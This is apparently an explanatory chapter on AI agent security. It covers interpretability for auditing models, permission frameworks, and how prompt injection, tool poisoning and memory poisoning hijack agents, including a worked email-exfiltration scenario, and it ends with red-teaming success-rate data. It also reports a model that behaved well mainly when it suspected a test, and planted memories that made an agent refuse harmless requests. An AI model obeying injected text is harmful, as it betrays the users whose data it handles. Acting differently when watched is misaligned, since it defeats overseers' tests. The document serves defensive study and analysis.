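*Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes. If it succeeded completely, a defender could read a model as a reviewer reads the three mail rules. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models into components and describe how these interact, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now prefers research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic has already used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, when it audited Claude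 Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains.

Anthropic made this change partly because an easier method, having a monitor read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

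The translation tools include the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy takes an *activation*, a list of numbers the model computes at some point in a text, and describes it in words. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the words alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that this test is indirect, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description itself.

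In one case the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to its own answer. A separate method supported this explanation. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A defender would want to know whether the model had planned to deceive, but the transcript alone does not show this.

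The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes over details and giving more weight to statements that recur at several points. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. An autoencoder that started training from entirely implausible descriptions learned to rebuild activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements remained implausible. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

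A *probe* is a simpler tool, a small classifier that checks activations for one concept. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is earning a good score by cheating on its task. Probes and autoencoders both need activations, which exist only while the model is processing text. They can flag a problem during a run or help explain it afterwards, but they cannot list in advance what the agent will do.

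Some research does work from the weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models given extra training with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This is fairly close to code review, but it requires a trusted original. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

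Looking inside a model can also show that a test result is misleading. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. It never did, but in more than 80 of them it said it suspected a test. When the researchers altered its activations to weaken this suspicion, it misbehaved in 0 to 5% of scenarios under most settings, and in up to 8 or 9% under others. A firm that tests its mail agent on invented messages could be misled in the same way, and it could not repeat Anthropic's check, which requires the model's weights. Henry also cites an experiment in which attackers with access to a probe, or control over training, stopped the probe from detecting anything.

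Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and Henry points out that the figures come from preliminary audits. If it holds up, it would remove a major obstacle to inspection, but a defender would still have to work out what the neurons do together when a new message arrives.

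### The trust-authorization mismatch

Giving an agent permissions in advance may seem unwise if nobody can establish what it will do. An agent's permissions stay the same throughout a task, while the reasons for trusting it change with everything it reads. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, calls this problem the "trust-authorization mismatch". For example, permission to read email allows an agent both to summarise meeting notes and to collect password-reset links.

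Their framework divides each action into three stages:

1. *Belief formation*: the agent builds a picture of the situation from its instructions, retrieved documents and tool results.
2. *Intent generation*: it plans what to do. Nothing has happened yet.
3. *Permission grant*: the system decides whether the planned action may go ahead.

The decision depends on a ratio of trust to risk. The system compares

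(*T*_B × *T*_I) / *R*_P

with a threshold. *T*_B, the trust in the agent's beliefs, is the product of three scores for the reliability of the sources, the model's confidence and the consistency of its conclusions. *T*_I, the trust in its intention, multiplies a score for the tool it wants to use by one for the safety of what that tool is likely to return. *R*_P, the risk, is the highest of three scores for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far the damage could spread. If the ratio is high, the action runs. In a middle range the system asks the user, and below that it blocks the action.

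This makes some sense for the mail agent. Suppose the firm has added a tool that forwards messages to any address, and a message arrives from a stranger. Its source gets a trust score of 0.1, the score Shi and colleagues give unverified web content, and the other trust scores are 1. Moving the message to a folder is easy to undo, so its risk might be 0.05 and the ratio 2. Forwarding a client's tax return might have a risk of 0.9, which gives a ratio of 0.11. The stranger's message would then be enough to justify moving it to a folder, but not forwarding the tax return.

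Shi and colleagues assign the numbers by hand, which is the weak point. Their main example is the Doubao AI Phone, a phone sold with a built-in agent, which reportedly got many users' accounts frozen in December 2025. When a user asked for help buying tickets, the agent tapped the screen so fast that the apps flagged it as a bot. Shi and colleagues calculate a ratio of 0.2 for this case, far below their threshold of 1.2, but they base the score for the safety of a tool's results on the speed of the taps, which is a different thing. They also add a term for the agent's "scheme" to the formula. In their other example, where hidden text in an advertisement tells an agent to transfer money, they base *T*_I on how well the action fits what the user was doing, a term that does not appear in the definition.

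The thresholds don't fit the scale either. No trust score in these examples exceeds 1. The money transfer has a risk of 1, so even a transfer that the user clearly requested could reach a ratio of only 1, and the threshold is 1.5. For the phone, the highest possible ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, which is also below the threshold, so the agent would have failed the check even if it had tapped as slowly as a person.

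Some parts of the framework can be measured. A harness can record where each piece of text came from, and a company can rank its actions by how hard they are to undo. A model's confidence is much harder to use. Rabanser and colleagues check it against how often the model is right, but it may be very high when an attacker has misled the model. Shi and colleagues say that finding a confidence measure an attacker cannot fake is an open problem. They describe the framework as a way to organise existing research, and it is more convincing in that role than as a formula for granting permissions.

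### What the undecidability proof leaves standing

Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions must fail. It relies on the *halting problem*. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a perfect verifier could tell, for any agent, whether it will ever attempt an action outside its permissions.
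2. Take any program *M* and any input *w*. Write an agent whose instructions are to ignore everything else, simulate *M* running on *w*, and carry out a forbidden deletion if and only if *M* stops.
3. Give this agent to the verifier. If the verdict is "unsafe", *M* stops. If it is "safe", *M* runs forever.
4. The verifier has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So no such verifier exists.

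This argument has little to do with language models. The same four steps would have worked for a Java agent written in 1999 that simulates *M* and then deletes files. Rice's theorem, which Shi and colleagues also cite, dates from 1953 and extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Designers of mobile agents worked under this limit from the start. Proof-carrying code avoids it by rejecting any program that arrives without a proof, even if the program is safe.

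Language models weaken the proof because it requires an agent that follows its instructions perfectly through a simulation of any length and ignores everything else it reads. If models could do that, indirect prompt injection would not work. Letting the agent run *M* as ordinary code would repair the proof, but the undecidability would then come from that code.

A system can also enforce permissions without predicting anything. When the agent attempts the forbidden deletion, a reference monitor checks the request and refuses it. This works whether or not *M* would ever have stopped. Shi and colleagues object that checking one step at a time misses danger that builds up. In their example, a harmless command lists files and the next one erases the disk. But the monitor also checks the second command and can block it.

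Their objection does hold when every step is permitted. The mail agent may read a message that contains a password-reset link, and it may forward messages. If it forwards that one to a stranger, the stranger can take over the account. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, call such combinations "unsafe action chains". A monitor that records earlier actions can stop some of them, for instance by blocking all forwarding outside the firm once the agent has opened a message with a reset link. But someone has to think of that rule in advance, and it will also block an accountant who has a good reason to do both.

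Software could do harm through permitted actions before language models existed, since the compiler in Hardy's story was allowed to write to the billing file. However, the programmer of a rule-based agent decides which sequences of actions can occur, and a reviewer can often list them. An LLM-based agent can use its tools in any order, so with six tools and ten steps there are about 60 million sequences, not counting differences in what the agent writes in each call.

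### Were conventional programs ever predictable?

One can object that this comparison makes earlier software look more transparent than it was. The three mail rules are a toy example. The core of the operating system GCOS III was far too large to test completely, and the mobile agent with the swapped addresses served an attacker even though its code was unchanged. A company that buys a large accounting package today does not read the code. It relies on tests, the supplier's reputation and limits on what the package can reach, and it can treat an LLM-based agent the same way.

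This objection is right about large programs, which is a good reason not to treat opacity as entirely new. However, engineers could respond to the problem in GCOS III by making the critical part small enough to verify. They can still do that for the harness and monitor of an LLM-based agent, but nobody yet knows how to do it for the model that reads a message and decides whether it is urgent.

LLM-based agents are also harder to repair. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Finding this cause took a research team with access to the model's activations and training data. A programmer who learns that the rule-based mail agent overlooks "Your bill for May" can add the word "bill" to rule 1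 and know exactly which other messages this will affect. But someone who adds a sentence to the LLM-based agent's instruction has to test the agent all over again.

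## How can text that an agent reads take control of it?

When a manager at the accounting firm adds a sentence to the mail agent's instruction, the model receives it as tokens in its context. It receives a sentence in a stranger's email in the same form. The second of the six assumptions, that data does not become instructions, therefore holds only if something separates the two.

The rule-based mail agent's code checks only whether the subject line contains the word "urgent", no matter what else a stranger writes there. The LLM-based agent's harness instead puts the email into the same context as the manager's request. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, describes the model's whole job as continuing this combined text in the most appropriate way.

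The harness marks where each part begins and ends with special tokens, called *role tags*, which label the part as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. But the model receives the tags in the same sequence as the text, and no separate program uses them to decide which passages the model may act on. Developers train models to rank a user's request above the text a tool returns. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions that a stranger has put in that text, but it may still follow them, because the weights that apply the ranking also process the stranger's text.

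### From a translation trick to indirect injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the request and output a mocking phrase instead. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. The next day, Willison (2022) named this *prompt injection* in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A few days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon got it to threaten the president.

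In these cases the attackers wrote to the model themselves, and the damage was mostly embarrassment. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and first demonstrated it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They attacked test applications they had built, which could search the web, send email and save notes. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the web page a user had open.

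Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a web page telling Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher posing as a journalist then asked Bing Chat about the weather. It answered, asked about the journalist's work and name, and later offered a link that would have passed the name to the attacker. The hidden text gave Bing Chat this goal but did not tell it how to persuade the user. Bing Chat also blocked some instructions when a user typed them but accepted them from a page. These individual demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible, but not how often they would work.

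### One email, step by step

Suppose the accounting firm lets its LLM-based agent search the whole mailbox and forward messages to any address.

1. A stranger sends an email that looks like a routine query about an invoice. One passage addresses any assistant that processes the mail, and presents sending clients' tax returns to an outside address as a normal part of handling the query.
2. The harness fetches the email and adds it to the context as a tool result, after the manager's instruction to file bills, throw out junk and forward anything urgent.
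3. The model generates a reply from the whole context. If the attack works, the reply is a call to search the mailbox for tax returns.
4. The harness checks that the agent may search the mailbox, runs the search and adds the tax returns to the context.
5. The model calls the forwarding tool with the stranger's address. The agent has permission to forward mail, so the harness sends the tax returns.
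6. The model files the original email under Bills, and the manager sees a tidy inbox.

The stranger has not stolen a password or changed any code, and every access check has worked as designed.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It worked in about half of tests. The email looked like a colleague's follow-up on a reorganisation, and it mixed several ordinary tasks with a request to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. OpenAI compares such attacks to social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people rather than machines. A filter that screens incoming text would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. To stop the theft at the accounting firm, the filter would have to determine whether the firm sends tax returns to that address.

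The mail agent is a confused deputy because it uses its right to open the firm's mailbox on behalf of the stranger, who has no such right. Willison made this connection in 2025, writing that language models "trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". The confusion goes further than in Hardy's story because the stranger supplies a new task. The user of Tymshare's compiler supplied only a file name, and the compiler treated it as a file name.

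Capabilities, Hardy's remedy, are also weaker here. The manager could give the mail agent separate tickets for reading tax returns and for sending mail, but the model would choose when to use them, and the stranger's text influences that choice.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The mail agent has all three. Removing any one of them stops the theft. The Frontier Model Forum suggests ways to do this for an email agent, and the table adapts them to the accounting firm.

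| What the firm removes | Why the theft fails | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data: the agent sees only the message it is sorting | It cannot find any tax returns | It sends false messages in the firm's name |
| Untrusted content: the agent reads only mail from approved senders | The model never receives the stranger's email | An attacker takes over an approved sender's account |
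| A way out: the agent can forward mail only to the duty manager | The tax returns stay inside the firm | It files the tax office's letters as junk |

If the agent also has a tool for deleting mail, a stranger's email could make it delete those letters. This attack needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do damage. Greshake and colleagues had already listed harms other than theft, such as false summaries, hidden sources and a service that stops working. In Poireault (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, the security researcher Ariel Fogel points out that attacks have worked with only two of the three elements present. This is consistent with Willison's trifecta, which concerns stolen data, but a firm that used it as a complete checklist would leave the tax office's letters unprotected from deletion. OpenAI uses broader terms that cover both theft and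 deletion. An attacker needs a *source*, which is a way to influence the agent, and a *sink*, which is an action that is dangerous in the wrong context.

It is also hard to be sure that an agent has no way to send data out. A request to load an image from a website can carry stolen data in the image's address. *Agentic AI and Security* recounts an attack on an agent that read tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. The company's Jira automatically received support requests from the public, and the attacker submitted one that told the agent to look for login tokens and add them to the ticket as a comment, which the public could read. Someone reviewing the agent's tools could easily have mistaken commenting on a ticket for an internal action.

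### Instructions in a tool's description

The stranger's email enters the context as a *tool result*, after the agent has called a tool. A *tool description* is usually in the context before the user asks for anything, because the model needs it to decide which tool to call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets users connect tools from many suppliers, and each supplier writes its own descriptions.

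Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name *tool poisoning* for attacks that hide instructions in these descriptions. Invariant, a security company, built a tool that added two numbers. Its description also contained instructions to read files of secret keys and pass their contents to the tool. Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the keys.

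In a second experiment, the adding tool's description contained a false rule about a trusted supplier's email tool. Cursor then sent all email to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. An attack like this can work even if the agent never calls the malicious tool.

In ordinary software, misleading documentation can cause a programmer to make a mistake, but it cannot change how a running program uses another function. In an LLM-based agent, a tool's description is part of the input that determines what the agent does, so it can change how the agent uses other tools. A supplier can also change a description after the user has approved the tool. Invariant recommends that the software check each description against a stored fingerprint. Like a code signature, the fingerprint can reveal only changes made after it was created.

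*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions alongside 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers. An attack counted as successful if the agent used a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, which happened in 36.5% of cases on average with the models of the time. The study also moved malicious commands from tests of tool results into descriptions, where they almost never worked. A command in an email can take effect immediately, but one in a description has to work as a standing rule for later requests. Good results against malicious emails are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle malicious descriptions.

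Tool descriptions may also be placed where the model gives them more weight than the user's request. Wang and colleagues put theirs in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions and which models learn to weight most heavily. Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly could then put an outsider's text above the user's request. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) warns that descriptions of a tool's behaviour are untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explain that even a read-only label is just a hint, so the tool may still make changes.

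### Instructions that wait in memory

An agent that keeps notes can carry a stranger's text from one task to another. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a test application built on GPT-4. Their injected text made the model save part of the attack as a note. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation. It then read the note, and the attack took effect again. The attack only made the application talk like a pirate, but the note could have contained more harmful instructions.

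In *memory poisoning*, an attacker plants text in an agent's memory to influence its later behavior. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted an invented policy in the memory of OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps. In later sessions, the agent cited the policy when it refused harmless requests.

Suppose a stranger's email in October leads the mail agent to save a note that the firm sends copies of its annual accounts to an auditor at a certain address. In January, an accountant asks the agent to send out the accounts. The harness adds the note to the context as the agent's own memory, and nothing shows that it came from a stranger. An investigator who looks only at January's records will find no suspicious email. Checking for the lethal trifecta one task at a time could also miss the problem, because the agent may not have had access to the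 accounts in October. The harness could record the source of each note, but if the model writes a note after reading ten emails, it could have come from any of them.

### SQL injection and macro viruses

Attackers were turning data into instructions long before language models. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a login page builds its query by pasting the visitor's name between two quotation marks. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then a command, which the database may run. This attack is called *SQL injection*, and Willison named prompt injection after it. A *parameterised query* prevents it by leaving a placeholder for the name in the query and sending the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name and never as part of the command.

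Microsoft Word files can contain macros, small programs that automate editing, and from 1995 attackers used them to write *macro viruses*, which spread through documents. In 1999 the Melissa virus mailed itself to the first 50 addresses in a victim's address book. Word stores macros separately from the text and runs them with their own interpreter, so people can turn macros off and still read the document. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros by default in files from the internet. Greshake and colleagues built an email application that used a language model and could spread an injected text to a user's contacts, much as Melissa did. But a language model has no separate interpreter to turn off, because it uses the same process to read an email and to follow an instruction.

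Willison at first hoped that developers could send instructions and data to a model separately, as they do to a database with a parameterised query. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two and was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison thought that separating them would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

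The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that a language model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. Prompt injection may therefore never have a fix as complete as parameterised queries are for SQL injection. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises organisations to limit the damage a successful attack can do. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches, and the NCSC fears a similar period of breaches with AI.

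This argument is incomplete, because a computer's memory also stores data and instructions in the same form. David C mentions processors that tag memory by purpose and enforce the separation. Tags therefore need something reliable to act on them. Role tags meet part of this requirement, because the provider's software adds them and can keep outsiders from forging them. A method called StruQ goes further and trains the model to follow such markers, whereas a database needs no training to treat a parameter as data. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that StruQ's success still depends on whether the model follows the markers.

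Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags matter inside four open models. They placed identical passages of web text inside different role tags and trained probes to recognise the tag from the model's activations. Since the text was the same each time, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then put real users' messages inside tool-output tags, the probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that this was user text, and at most 20% that it was tool output.

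Ye and colleagues also hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied the text around the command, sometimes stating that it came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of cases in the group that the probes scored as least like user text, and in 70% in the group scored as most like it. In these models, sounding like the user mattered more than the tag. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep their sources apart better.

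Even perfectly reliable tags would not solve the whole problem, because the firm wants the content of an email to influence what the agent does with it. In a database, a visitor's name can determine which records a query finds but cannot turn the query into a deletion. Ordinary code around the model can impose a similar limit. For example, a design called CaMeL fixes the agent's steps before it reads any untrusted text. The NCSC's claim is therefore convincing for the model alone, but a larger system may be able to offer firmer guarantees.

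### Training models to rank their sources

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking that tells a model which instruction to follow when two conflict. OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that source *i* allows, starting with the highest-ranked source. Then

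*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one reply is in both sets, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ otherwise.

If the developer has forbidden the mail agent to send anything outside the firm, that rule eliminates every reply that sends tax returns to a stranger before the stranger's request is considered, so the model should ignore the request. But if the developer never mentioned outside mail, the agent could sort the inbox as the manager asked and also send the tax returns. Because the two requests do not conflict, the model should carry out both under a literal reading of the formula. OpenAI classes tool output as untrusted, and its tests count obeying a malicious command as a failure, but a ranking that only settles conflicts does not cover requests that nobody thought to forbid.

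Guo and colleagues train models on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, that a short program can grade.

1. A second model, the attacker, writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model break the rule.
2. The attacker tries the message out, sees whether it worked and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. The model under training answers the final version several times, and the program grades each answer.
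4. Training makes the answers that kept the rule more likely.

Some tasks only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential. Without such tasks in its training, the model learned to refuse too much.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's score on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections from 44% to 100%. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack the model on the training tasks and let them refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after. The trained model did slightly worse on measures of how much people like its answers.

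A model might resist an injected command because it recognises that the text comes from a tool, or because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. Only the first would protect it against unfamiliar attacks, and Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on recognising known ones. OpenAI's results only partly support this conclusion. The trained model also improved on attacks and kinds of task it had not been trained on, so it had learned more than how to recognise known attacks. But a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks did not mean that the model could withstand people who kept trying. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. An attacker model that had practised on easier targets got through to GPT-5.6 models that had resisted every attempt by earlier automated methods.

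## How often do such attacks succeed?

Testers usually report a model's resistance to prompt injection as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on who attacks, how much they know and what counts as a success. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the rate has ranged from 0.5% to 8%.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

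The lowest of these figures comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses. Several AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute supported the competition, and the results appeared in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

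The competition used 41 scenarios. In each, an agent worked on an ordinary task, and the participant wrote one piece of text that the agent would read while doing it. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes the body of a marketing email. That email has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed the attack. In most scenarios, an attack had to achieve both to succeed.

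The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. They saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger who writes to the accounting firm has to guess what its mail agent can do. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Ten of the 13 models also ran with their written reasoning switched off, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally run around their models.

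Other rules made the attackers' task harder. The agent had only one turn, so attackers could not follow up a first message with a second. An attack also counted as a success only if the agent hid the harmful action, though someone stealing the firm's tax returns may not need the theft to stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in about 24% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

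The rates also include every rough draft. Participants could try a text, look at the agent's response and ask for a verdict only if it seemed promising. They asked for a verdict 67,634 times, and about 13% of these submissions succeeded. An attacker who tests an email privately before sending it is closer to this situation. Calling the rates an "upper bound" is therefore too strong, because although the participants knew more than most real attackers do, the average includes many attempts that a determined criminal would have discarded.

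Success rates also varied by type of task, at 4.8% against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% against those that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against those that wrote code. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's capability.

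After the competition, 2,679 of the successful attacks were run again on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a resistant model and expect them to work on weaker ones. One participant told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and this template worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

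### Old attacks and new ones

In an earlier competition, the success rate depended heavily on which attempts one counts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants sent 1.8 million prompt injections over a month to agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000, or a little over 3%, made an agent break its rules. Zou and colleagues then used the data to build a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks for testing models, which had success rates close to 100% against every agent they tested. The 3% figure covers everything participants tried, while the benchmark starts from what they learned.

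The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had already measured this difference in a more controlled way. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, travel, chat and banking. CAISI chose a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted the usual attacks better than most models.

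1. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo hijacked the agent in 11% of cases.
2. Staff from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the office tasks.
3. They tried the new attacks on office tasks that they had not used while writing them. The best one succeeded in 81% of cases.
4. They moved the attacks to the other three environments, where these also worked.

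The model was the same in every step, so a buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly misjudged it. The third and fourth steps also make it unlikely that the attacks worked only because of a quirk of particular tasks.

CAISI also recommends looking at each harmful task separately, because an average counts minor and serious harms equally. Its staff tested five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the agent was much less likely to steal files than to complete some of the other tasks. Downloading and running a malicious program had both a high success rate and serious consequences, since it could give the attacker control of the user's computer.

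Any fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers train against it. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Competitions bring in new attacks, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents competitions as a way to measure how well defences hold up against attackers who adapt.

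### What a low rate means when attackers can try again

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker who fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one successful attack would be 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. If the accounting firm received one malicious email every working day, its agent would have a 71% chance of obeying at least one in a year of 250 working days.

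Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose an agent is immune in half of scenarios and each attempt has a 1% chance of success in the other half. The average rate is still 0.5%, but after 500 attempts the attacker succeeds in about half of scenarios instead of 92%, because repetition doesn't help in the immune half.

The competition results look more like this second case. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each had had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only 13. Participants may have caused some of this gap by concentrating on scenarios that looked easy, but tests with a fixed number of attempts show the same pattern.

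CAISI repeated each of its five harmful tasks 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan allowed up to 100 attempts when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 with stronger attacks. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for up to 200 attempts on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operates a computer through its screen.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
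|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the success rate for a hundred. Even so, the measured figures suggest that relying on the model alone is risky. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 only 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, but more than half the time with 100 attempts.

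Because attempts are not independent, an attacker with many targets can succeed more often than the average rate suggests. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on models from the Claude and GPT families. Suppose a criminal finds an email that hijacks the accounting firm's agent and sends it to a thousand other firms that use the same agent in the same way. A success rate of 0.5% would suggest about five victims, but there could be 500 if that email works half the time.

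The formula also ignores that attackers learn from failure, which raises their chances with each attempt, and that defenders who notice a suspicious email can block the sender or change the agent. It is useful mainly for showing that a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

### The models of late 2026

Developers have since replaced every model in the March paper with a newer one. They publish safety tests of each new model in a *system card*, and Anthropic's give the most detail on prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 competition attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% with 15. The rates for the slightly older Claude Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. The best model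 from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

These results show real progress, but people had written the attacks for other models. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from practice. Gray Swan trained one version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. It then trained a stronger version for longer, with more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason first and had no extra protection against prompt injection.

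| Model | Earlier Shade attacker | Stronger Shade attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |
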